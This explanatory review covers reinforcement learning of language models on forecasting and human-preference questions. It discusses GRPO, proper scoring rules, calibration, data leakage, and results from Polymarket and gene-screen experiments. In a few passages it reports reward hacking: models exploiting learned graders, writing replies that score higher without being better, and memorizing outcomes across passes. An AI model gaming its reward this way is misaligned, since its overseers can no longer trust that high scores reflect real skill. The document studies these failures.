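# Reinforcement learning from final outcomes on forecasting and human-preference questions

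## Background: rewarding a probability when only the outcome is known

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models (programs that write text a word or so at a time) use it to teach step-by-step reasoning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems, because a computer can check the answers. Lambert (2026) describes this training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as the newest kind of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful system.

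Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to questions with no answer key, such as whether a central bank will cut rates by June or which of two replies a user will prefer. The best answer to such a question is a probability, but the trainer never sees the correct probability. The trainer gets only an outcome label, sometimes weeks later, showing whether the event happened or which reply the user preferred. The label contains no assessment of the reasoning behind the answer.

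### How the training works

The model writes several separate answers to a question, called rollouts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A program gives each rollout a single number as a reward. The training algorithm then computes each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline, often the average reward of all the rollouts for that question. In the update step, the algorithm changes the model's weights so that words in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and words in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely. Advantages further from zero produce larger changes.

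A popular algorithm of this type is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model tries an algebra problem four times and gets it right once, for a reward of 1 against three zeros. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. (Dividing by the spread causes trouble once outcomes are noisy.) DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the report on its reasoning model of that name, used 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per training step. The full algorithm also has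 two brakes: a limit on how much one update can gain by shifting a rollout's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

GRPO gives every word of a rollout the same advantage, so a lucky guess at the end of bad reasoning reinforces the reasoning too.

### Checkable answers, future events and matters of taste

Luck of that sort is rare with mathematics problems. DeepSeek-AI compared the model's final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases. A correct answer always earns full marks immediately. The company did not use neural networks to grade reasoning problems, because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale training.

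One question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The forecast date was January 15. Nobody could look up the answer that day, and a forecast of 20% might have been exactly right whether or not the announcement came. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, call this the problem of noise and sparsity, because outcomes are partly chance and there are few similar events over which to average the chance out. They add that a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, while a guess at the answer to an olympiad problem almost never is, so a model can collect a good deal of reward without learning to reason about the future.

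People can disagree about questions of preference without anyone being mistaken. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. For open-ended requests like this, DeepSeek-AI did use a learned reward model, a separate network that scores replies by how much people are expected to like them. But it used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning. Longer training with them led to reward hacking, in which the model finds replies that score higher without being any better.

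### Scoring a stated probability

A reward for forecasts has to turn a probability and a yes-or-no outcome into one number. If the model states probability $q$ and the outcome $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score is $(q-y)^2$. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Lower is better, so the score's negative can be used as a reward. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is $\ln q$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't.

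A forecast of 90% does well on both rules when the event happens, with a Brier score of 0.01 and a log score of −0.11. When the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.81 and −2.30. The Brier score can never be worse than 1, but the log score falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. When Turtel and colleagues train on the log score, they keep every forecast between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the score can't fall below about −6.9. They also found that models trained on different scoring rules behave somewhat differently.

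What the two rules share is that neither gives a forecaster any reason to shade the truth. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really hold, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let $p$ be the true probability of the event. The expected loss from reporting $q$ is

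$$
\begin{aligned}
E[(q-y)^2] &= p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \\
&= p - 2pq + q^2 \\
&= p(1-p) + (q-p)^2
\end{aligned}
$$

The forecaster can't change the first term, $p(1-p)$. The second term is the squared difference between the report and the true probability, so it is zero only when $q = p$. If the true probability is 70%, an honest report of 70% has an expected loss of 0.21, while reporting 50% raises it to 0.25 and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. The trainer doesn't need to know $p$, because events with probability $p$ happen with frequency $p$ over many questions, and the average loss therefore approximates the expected loss.

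It is tempting to skip the squares and simply pay the model 1 for picking the side that comes true. Suppose the model answers "yes" in a fraction $q$ of its rollouts. Its expected reward is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)q$$

which is a straight line in $q$. Whenever $p$ is above one half the line slopes upward, and training pushes $q$ all the way to 1. Below one half it pushes $q$ to 0. On a 70% event, a model that says "yes" in 70% of its rollouts earns 0.58 on average, and one that always says "yes" earns 0.70. The same algebra covers a model that states $q$ as a number and receives $1-|q-y|$, the unsquared gap taken from 1. So the square, which looks like a technicality, is what puts the best report at $p$ instead of at one of the ends.

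### Calibration, discrimination and plain chance

A Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration by sorting forecasts into bins, finding the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting half.

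Take ten questions, five of which resolve "yes", and three imaginary forecasters.

| Forecasts | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 90% on the five that happen, 80% on the five that don't | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.325 |
| 80% on five questions, of which four happen; 20% on the rest, of which one happens | 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 |

If half the events in a set of questions happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which events are more likely. A second forecaster says 90% for every event that happens and 80% for every event that doesn't. These forecasts separate the two groups perfectly but get a worse Brier score, because the 80% forecasts are far too high. Reading 90% as "yes" and 80% as "no" would fix the second forecaster's score, but no relabelling would help the first. A model whose Brier score falls during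 training may therefore have learned something about how events unfold, or it may only have learned to give less extreme probabilities.

Some of the loss comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which no available information could remove. For example, nobody can do better than giving a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on a four. Other uncertainty comes from ignorance. Someone who hasn't read the news might put a bill's chances in parliament at 50%, and an hour's reading might shift that estimate a long way. The "true probability" in the proof above has to mean the probability given the information in hand. If the reading splits a set of 50% questions into one half that deserve 90% and another half that deserve 10%, the unavoidable loss $p(1-p)$ drops from 0.25 to 0.09. A single outcome can't separate the two sorts of uncertainty, because both can produce surprises.

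Individual updates can also go in the wrong direction by chance. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90%, and one rollout states 90% while another states 60%. Nine times in ten the event happens, the rewards are −0.01 and −0.16, and training reinforces the better forecast. The tenth time the rewards are −0.81 and −0.36, and training reinforces the worse one. The better forecast has a lower average loss, 0.09 against 0.18, so it wins over many questions but may not over a handful.

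### Past events as future ones

Training needs thousands of questions, and waiting for new ones to resolve is slow. Researchers can instead use questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing in its original training data was written. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model with a cutoff of November 30, 2023 and a question, dated December 12, about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by the following June. The question resolved on March 14, 2024, so anyone training the model after that day knows the answer, though the model does not. Such a question can stand in for one about the future, provided that any news the model reads also predates the question. In the tariff case, Turtel and colleagues showed the model articles from January 15 or earlier and took the outcome from later ones.

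The danger is leakage, which is information about the outcome that reaches the model before it forecasts. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish leakage through the original training data from leakage through the evidence, as when a search tool returns an article from after the event. According to Lee and colleagues, several reports in 2024 put language models close to the best human forecasters, but later analyses found both kinds of leakage. Some test questions had resolved before the model's cutoff, and some search results dated from after the resolution. The analyses also found samples too small to support the claims. The wording of a question can leak the outcome too. For example, few people would ask whether an obscure candidate will win a primary until she has won it, so a question that names her suggests that she won.

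Dates can also reveal the answer, as Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. A question like "will this happen by December?" resolves early only if the event happens, so setting the simulated forecast date by counting back from the resolution date gives the model information about the outcome. The paper instead based its forecast dates on the period from the opening date to the official closing date.

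Leakage inflates test scores, but it is worse in training, because rewarding rollouts that recalled or inferred the answer makes the model better at doing so.

### A preference as one draw from a probability

Human judgements fit the same frame if we don't assume that one answer is correct. If seven in ten people prefer reply A to reply B, a rater picked at random has a 70% chance of preferring A. A preference label records that rater's choice. It is a single outcome that had a probability, like rain on a day when the forecast gave a chance of rain.

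The usual way to get from labels back to probabilities is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score $r$ and sets

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 0.85 means 70%, and a lead of 2.2 means 90%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Lambert explains that fitting a reward model means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the labelled pairs. This loss is the log score with its sign flipped, so the standard reward model is already a probability forecaster that learned from outcomes under a proper scoring rule, although people rarely describe it that way.

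The model may not fit people's actual preferences well. Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and on complicated questions can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. A 70% preference is also ambiguous in a way that a 70% chance of rain is not. It might mean that seven in ten people firmly prefer A, or that everyone is torn but leans slightly towards A, and single verdicts from different raters can't distinguish the two.

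The labels also do not always come from people. To train its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-AI had one of its earlier models judge each pair of replies four times, with their order shuffled, and kept only the pairs with a clear margin. The resulting 66,000 pairs leave out the close calls, for which a probability near 50% would have been the right answer.

### Two early attempts to learn from outcomes

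Halawi and colleagues tested 14 language models without access to news. Most had Brier scores of about 0.25 or worse, no better than forecasting 50% every time. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, compared with 0.149 for the combined human forecasts on prediction platforms. So they built a system that searches for news, summarizes it, reasons about it several times and averages the resulting forecasts.

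One component was a model trained on the successful forecasts of earlier models. The team generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning, each with a forecast, on questions that had already resolved, and kept those whose forecast had a better Brier score than the crowd's. This is imitation of selected examples, not reinforcement learning, but because the examples are selected by outcome, it has the familiar problem of teaching overconfidence. If the crowd says 70% and the event happens, every forecast above 70% beats the crowd's, including 99%. To counter this, the team discarded forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with it before training on them. That left 13,253 examples, and they used the 6,000 most recent.

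The finished system scored 0.179. It scored 0.186 without the fine-tuned model and 0.206 without either the fine-tuned model or the news, so the news improved the score nearly three times as much as the fine-tuning did. Because the crowd's forecasts were used in both the filter and the target, the experiment can't isolate the effect of training on outcomes alone.

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained two small models without using crowd forecasts. The models were Phi-4 and a compact version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote two different forecasts for each of 9,800 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and the forecast closer to the outcome was labeled as preferred. If the event didn't happen, for example, 4% was preferred to 8%. The models were then trained on these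 pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. DPO uses a loss with the Bradley-Terry form and needs no separate reward model.

On 2,300 later questions, Phi-4's Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200 and the DeepSeek model's from 0.212 to 0.197, about level with the much larger GPT-4o at 0.196. As a control, Turtel and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same material with the winners assigned at random. The Phi-4 copy scored 0.214 and the DeepSeek copy 0.212, so most of Phi-4's gain and all of the DeepSeek model's came from the outcomes rather than from exposure to more news. One weakness is that they collected news as of 14 days before each question resolved, which ties the forecast to the resolution date, a problem Halawi and colleagues had warned about.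 It is hard to tell how much this helped the trained models.

Ranking has its own flaw, which is that it favours extreme forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the higher of two forecasts wins 70% of the time, even when the two are 99% and an accurate 70%. The results are consistent with this. The share of questions on which the DeepSeek model had an excellent Brier score, below 0.05, rose from 23% to 33%, while the share with a terrible one, above 0.5, rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Bolder forecasts improved scores on average here, though better discrimination could produce much the same pattern. Using each forecast's negative Brier score as its reward removes the incentive to exaggerate, at least in expectation, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this three months later.

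## Polymarket questions and a 14-billion-parameter forecaster

The three researchers behind the ranking experiment wrote *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* with two more colleagues, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in November 2025. They kept one of their two small models, the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but changed the training signal to score each forecast individually. They tested the trained model on 1,265 questions in the published paper and 3,300 in an earlier version, so some figures differ slightly between the two.

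### The questions and the reward

On Polymarket, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. The team collected about 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the site and generated another 100,000 with software from Lightning Rod Labs, where three of the five authors work. For each market, the team picked one random forecast date between the opening and the scheduled close. This fixed a weakness of the ranking experiment, in which the date depended on when the question resolved. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, reasoned, and gave a probability. Every training question resolved before the earliest test question.

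Later information could still leak in. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that search engines with a date limit sometimes return pages edited after that date. They also suspect that the engines rank old articles by what has since become important. For example, a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gives prominence to the city's Institute of Virology.

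Using only resolved questions can also leak information about the answers. Suppose someone in 2025 picks a resolved question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. The answer has to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model in training wouldn't need to work this out. If most long-dated questions in its training set had resolved early because something happened, reinforcement would teach it to raise its forecast whenever the deadline was far away.

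The reward was the negative Brier score, $-(q-y)^2$, or −1 if the program found no valid probability in the answer. A forecast's reward is at most zero, so if a missing forecast also received zero, the model would do best by never giving one. In testing, the team scored a missing forecast as if it were 50%, a loss of 0.25. Using that value in training would have been risky, because a badly overconfident model can lose more than 0.25 on average and could then increase its reward by not giving a forecast.

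### Four algorithms

The team compared four ways of training the model on outcomes. The first was ordinary GRPO, with four rollouts per question. The second was a modified GRPO that does not divide by the spread of rewards. The team thinks this division causes overconfidence because it shrinks the rare, large losses. The third was ReMax, a 2023 algorithm that also skips the division. The team's version of ReMax subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group average that GRPO uses. The fourth was DPO, which the ranking experiment also used.

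In the earlier version of the paper, where training used only the 10,000 Polymarket questions, ReMax reached a Brier score of 0.197. DPO scored 0.205, modified GRPO 0.206, ordinary GRPO 0.210 and the untrained model 0.214. ReMax also used twice GRPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, so its lead may not come from the different baseline.

Adding the 100,000 generated questions barely changed the ReMax model's score, which moved from 0.197 to 0.195, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.28). Averaging seven forecasts from the larger run lowered the score to 0.193. The model may have learned less from the generated questions than from the real ones, or a page of headlines may limit how well any model of this size can forecast.

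### One pass, in date order

Except under DPO, the model saw each question once, in date order, and received the outcome immediately afterwards. Training on mathematics problems often repeats the same problems several times, but the team reports that further passes through forecasting questions lead to "severe over-fitting" because the model in effect "learns the future".

If an event happened, the first training pass makes high forecasts on that question more likely, along with the sentences that led to them. On a second pass, the model can score well by repeating them without weighing the evidence again. The update then reinforces the repetition, because a 95% forecast gets the same reward whether the model remembered it or argued for it well.

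Training on questions in date order prevents one question from leaking the answer to another. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and is then asked who will win the primaries. But date order also shortens the forecasting range. If a question has a forecast date in March and resolves in June, the model has already learned some outcomes from April and May by the time it reaches the question, so it is predicting only a few weeks ahead instead of three months. Paleka and colleagues conclude that sorted training teaches only short-range prediction, and they would prefer some way to penalize memorization directly.

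Later experience suggests that a second pass is less risky than the team's warning implies. The recipe in Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, written for the company's training service, makes two passes over 1,024 questions and tests the model on later events during training. Qwen3.8-27B's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.174 on the first pass, worsened to 0.193 halfway through the second, and finished at 0.171. GLM-5.3 went from 0.205 to 0.159, then 0.169, then 0.153. Neither model collapsed, but most of the improvement came on the first pass, and scores swung more during the second pass than they improved by the end of it. The recipe also trains only a small set of added weights, which probably leaves less room for memorizing. In the 2025 comparison, DPO went over its data four times and scored about as well as modified GRPO did in one pass.

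*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) did not separate its training and validation questions by date. In an October 2026 note, Levy regrets this, calling it bad practice, but adds that in his current experience it doesn't affect results. This is one person's impression, and his models were also trained on each question only once.

Most researchers have kept the precaution anyway, since it takes little effort. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a single training pass over about 2,100 Polymarket questions, with test questions that all resolve after the training ones. A more thorough remedy is to wait for real events. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an agent trained day by day on live questions, with the same negative Brier reward and −1 for an invalid answer. After eight days, the researchers tested each day's copy of the agent on one set of 500 questions and found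 that the forecasts had improved.

### Forecasts of zero and broken sentences

With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question was whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with Macron that day. The model's reasoning described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero", but its final answer was zero. Another answer included the words "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", although a probability of 1 leaves no room for error.

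Lee and colleagues regard forecasts that drift towards 0% and 100% as a likely sign that a model isn't properly searching and reasoning. The Ukraine answer doesn't quite fit that explanation, because its argument is sensible until the last step, where the model rounds "almost zero" to zero. The Brier score barely penalizes that step. If the true chance is 3%, answering 0 adds only $(0-0.03)^2 = 0.0009$ to the expected loss.

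A high share of extreme forecasts can be appropriate, because the answer may already be fairly clear on a random date in a market's life. However, ordinary GRPO's bolder forecasts scored worse than those of the other trained models, though slightly better than the untrained model's.

Modified GRPO put only 7.9% of its forecasts in the extreme ranges, but its text became less coherent. In an answer about the quarterback Patrick Mahomes, the model started in English and switched to Chinese mid-sentence. Other answers broke off partway through a word and resumed somewhere else. The reward depends only on the final number, so when a garbled paragraph precedes a good forecast, training makes both more likely.

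### Checks on the text, and a reward for explaining

For the run with the generated questions, the team added limits on length, a rule for stopping training early, and a program that deducted reward for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations. The model placed 13.1% of its forecasts in the extreme ranges and wrote more readable text, although a few mangled phrases remained. Because the team introduced the checks together with ten times as many new questions, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

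Most of these checks concern the form of an answer, as does the −1 for a missing probability. The published version also rewards the quality of the explanation, a different kind of signal because it doesn't come from the outcome. Suppose an event happens after one rollout gave it 70% with a thin explanation and another gave it 60% with a fuller one. Their Brier rewards are −0.09 and −0.16. If the fuller explanation added 0.1 (an invented figure) to its rollout's reward, training would reinforce the worse forecast.

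As long as the bonus doesn't depend on the reported probability, an honest probability is still the best report for any given piece of reasoning. But the bonus makes reasoning more common when the grading program scores it as a good explanation, so the model is trained on a second reward as well as on outcomes.

However, the objection doesn't undermine the main result. In the earlier version, the ReMax model trained on 10,000 questions had none of these checks and accounts for 0.017 of the 0.021 improvement. Turtel and colleagues gave no reward for the reasoning in their 2026 comparison of scoring rules.

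### Level with o1, behind the market

The team mainly compared its model with o1, then a leading reasoning model from OpenAI, and with the Polymarket price at the time of each forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score, published version | Brier score, earlier version | ECE, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.162 | 0.043 |
| Trained 14-billion-parameter model | 0.190 | 0.193 | 0.042 |
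| o1 | 0.202 | 0.197 | 0.090 |
| Same model before training | 0.215 | 0.214 | 0.118 |

In the published figures, training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model is slightly more accurate than o1, but in the earlier version that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.23). Its calibration error is less than half of o1's, a much clearer difference.

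The trained model's calibration error was practically the same as the market's, but its Brier score was far worse. Most of that gap must therefore come from discrimination, meaning that traders were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Levy attributes the modest results of such training to the noise in single outcomes, and he trained his own models on market prices.

Matching o1 was a respectable result for a small model in 2025, but the standard is now higher. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

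### How a less accurate forecaster can make a profit

The team also ran a simulation in which each model bet against the market. A model bought one share in "yes" if its probability was above the market price and one share in "no" if it was below. In the earlier version, each purchase cost a cent more than the market price to account for fees and the difficulty of trading at exactly the quoted price. The published version reports a profit of $52 on $433 of bets, a return of 12%.

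A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit by betting against it, because the bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the market price. Suppose the market price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the model forecasts 90%. The model's expected Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.08. But it buys "yes" for 51 cents, and the share is worth 60 cents on average, so its expected profit is 9 cents per share.

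If the market is exactly right at 70% and the model forecasts 60%, the model pays 31 cents for a "no" share worth 30. Its forecast is again worse than the market's, but it loses only one cent. A few gains of the first kind can cover many losses of this kind. So a profit, if it isn't luck, is evidence that the forecasts contained some information missing from the prices. It doesn't mean that someone who wants to know the chance of an event should rely on the model and ignore the market.

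Almost all the gains came from questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 cents. The earlier version shows a similar pattern, with an average edge of about ten percentage points where the market was least certain and none where it was more than 80% confident. The team suggests that prices in confident markets may reflect information missing from the model's day-old headlines. Some of the uncertain markets may also have had few traders. The earlier simulation excluded only markets with no trading, whereas *Do Your Own Research* required a volume of at least $5,000. In a thin market the last price may be old, and a real buyer might not find anyone willing to sell near it.

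The earlier version also reported that the trained model made $127 and o1 made $92 when each model bet only if its disagreement with the market exceeded its own calibration error. Most of the difference came from the trained model placing more bets, 2,193 to o1's 1,718, because its smaller calibration error gave it a lower threshold. The profit per bet was nearly the same, 5.8 cents for the trained model and 5.4 cents for o1.

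Luck can also make a model look skilled, because one election can decide dozens of markets at once, and a model that favors the right outcome tends to do well on all of them. The team estimated its margin of error by resampling individual questions, which treats them as independent and probably makes the margin too narrow. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and, for a finished system, trading in live markets.

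Beating the market on accuracy is still very hard. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11, 2026, all of which could see the market price. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than that price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Future-as-Label

In January 2026 the company tried a simpler design on a larger model. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 generated questions. The reward was the log score alone. They used GRPO without the division, sampled four rollouts per question, and trained for 160 steps of 32 questions each, which is exactly one pass through the questions.

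A program wrote each question using only news from before the forecast date, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news to decide what had happened. This avoids a problem found by Paleka and colleagues, that questions written from news of the outcome can be so lopsided that a weak classifier gets over 80% of them right. Discarding the questions Gemini couldn't confidently settle may still tilt the set towards events that newspapers cover.

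Gemini's mistakes matter as well. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for automatic resolution in a similar project. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong in each direction, an event with true probability $p$ receives a "yes" label with probability

$$p(1-\epsilon) + (1-p)\epsilon$$

and this is the number that a proper scoring rule rewards. At an error rate of 3%, the best report for a certain event is 97%. A model that trains on such labels learns never to be quite sure.

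Turtel and colleagues tested the model on another 500 generated questions and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. The Metaculus set is the better test because the company's software was not used to write it.

| Model | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: ECE | Generated: Brier score | Generated: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
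| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

On Metaculus, the Brier score improved by 27% and the calibration error halved. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times its size. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model helped only slightly on one set and hurt on the other, so averaging out random variation doesn't explain the gain.

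The untrained model's score of 0.247, though, is hardly better than answering 50% every time, and much of the trouble was overconfidence. The calibration part of a Brier score is roughly the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies, which can't be smaller than the square of the average gap. With an average gap of 0.218, miscalibration added at least $0.218^2 \approx 0.047$ to the untrained model's score. Learning to give less extreme numbers, with no better understanding of events, could therefore explain two thirds or more of the total improvement of 0.068. This estimate is rough because there were fewer than 30 questions per bin, so chance inflates the measured gaps. The same calculation on the generated questions gives 0.030 out of 0.045. A measure of discrimination such as AUROC would have helped show how much more the model had learned.

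There is also a small risk that the outcomes of late training questions could postdate early test forecasts. Training forecasts run up to January 30, 2025, test forecasts start on February 1, and questions took from days to several weeks to resolve. The 2025 experiment was stricter, requiring every training question to resolve before the test period.

*Future-as-Label* comes from Lightning Rod, which employs all four authors and sells this kind of training. The company's *Custom AI for your business* advertises models that learn from a customer's own records, for example to predict whether a deal will close this quarter. Lightning Rod has published the training data and the model's weights, so outsiders can check the result. It reports that a later model, Foresight v3, took first place in March 2026 on ProphetArena, a forecasting benchmark from the University of Chicago, and in July came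 within range of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench. Those benchmarks are better evidence of skill than a test set the company generated itself, but they don't measure how much of the skill came from training on outcomes.

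## Gene experiments and the overconfidence caused by GRPO

The Polymarket team blamed ordinary GRPO's extreme forecasts on standard-deviation normalization, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. That explanation is hard to check on real events because nobody knows their true probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested it first on simulated questions whose probabilities they had set, then on laboratory data about genes.

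### Twenty categories with known chances

The simulation had 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Bereket and Leskovec drew a probability between 0 and 1 for each category, then made the answer to each question in it "yes" with that probability. The forecaster was a table of adjustable weights rather than a language model, with one weight for each pairing of a category with a possible forecast from 1% to 99%. The reward was the log score, so the best forecast for each category was its probability of "yes".

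They trained the table with four algorithms that compute the advantage differently. Two were ordinary GRPO and GRPO without the division. The other two were REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward. The results are in the table below, together with those of the gene experiment.

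| Algorithm | ECE: simulation | ECE: genes | AUROC: simulation | AUROC: genes | Accuracy: simulation | Accuracy: genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Under ordinary GRPO, the table's forecasts became 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. These forecasts explain all three of its simulation scores. Rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 average 75% in the upper half, so a forecast of 99% there is about 24 points too high on average, which matches the calibration error of 0.239. AUROC falls because a 55% category and a 95% category now get the same forecast. Accuracy measures only how often the forecast is on the right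 side of 50%, so it doesn't change, and a developer who tracked it alone would have missed the overconfidence.

Bereket and Leskovec also varied the limit on how much one update can gain by shifting a rollout's probability. Even a very tight limit made almost no difference to any of the algorithms, which leaves the division as the cause.

### Predicting what happens when a gene is turned down

The second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and data from a 2022 laboratory screen. The screen used a form of CRISPR to turn down the activity of each of about 2,000 genes and measured the effect on gene activity in individual cells. Bereket and Leskovec summarized these measurements as 50 patterns of activity, or phenotypes, and described each to the model using 15 marker genes. The model had to estimate the chance, from 1% to 99%, that turning down a particular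 gene would strongly affect a particular phenotype. The genes turned down in the test questions were different from those turned down in the training questions.

The result was much the same as in the simulation. Ordinary GRPO had a calibration error of 0.292, against 0.036 to 0.040 for the other three methods, with nearly equal accuracy. Much of the uncertainty is probably ignorance of cell biology rather than chance, but GRPO still makes the model overconfident because training uses only one label per question in either case.

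Two of Bereket and Leskovec's choices affect how well the results generalize. Ordinary GRPO's reward on the validation questions began to fall early in training, but they tested it at the same late step as the other methods to see how it changed with further training. Stopping earlier would probably have given a less overconfident model. They also balanced the data so that half the answers were "yes", although strong effects are rare in the actual screen. A model calibrated on the balanced set would greatly overestimate the chance of a strong effect for a randomly chosen gene and phenotype.

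Training made 16 passes over the same questions, and the three algorithms without the division reached their best validation reward on the fifteenth pass, although the Polymarket team had warned of severe over-fitting after a single pass. The harm from repetition evidently depends on the data. Gene questions, at least, contain no news or dates that could make one answer reveal another.

### Why the bolder forecast wins

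Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and two rollouts forecast 60% and 90%. The 60% forecast is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss of the 60% forecast | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Brier loss of the 90% forecast | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of the 90% forecast, no division | +0.075 | −0.225 | −0.015 |
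| Advantage of the 90% forecast, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The 90% forecast scores 0.15 higher than the 60% forecast in seven cases out of ten and 0.45 lower in the other three. Without the division by the standard deviation, the rare large losses outweigh the frequent small gains, and training correctly favours 60%. The standard deviation of the two rewards is 0.075 when the event happens and 0.225 when it doesn't, so dividing by it turns every gain into +1 and every loss into −1. Training then reinforces the 90% forecast because it scores higher more often.

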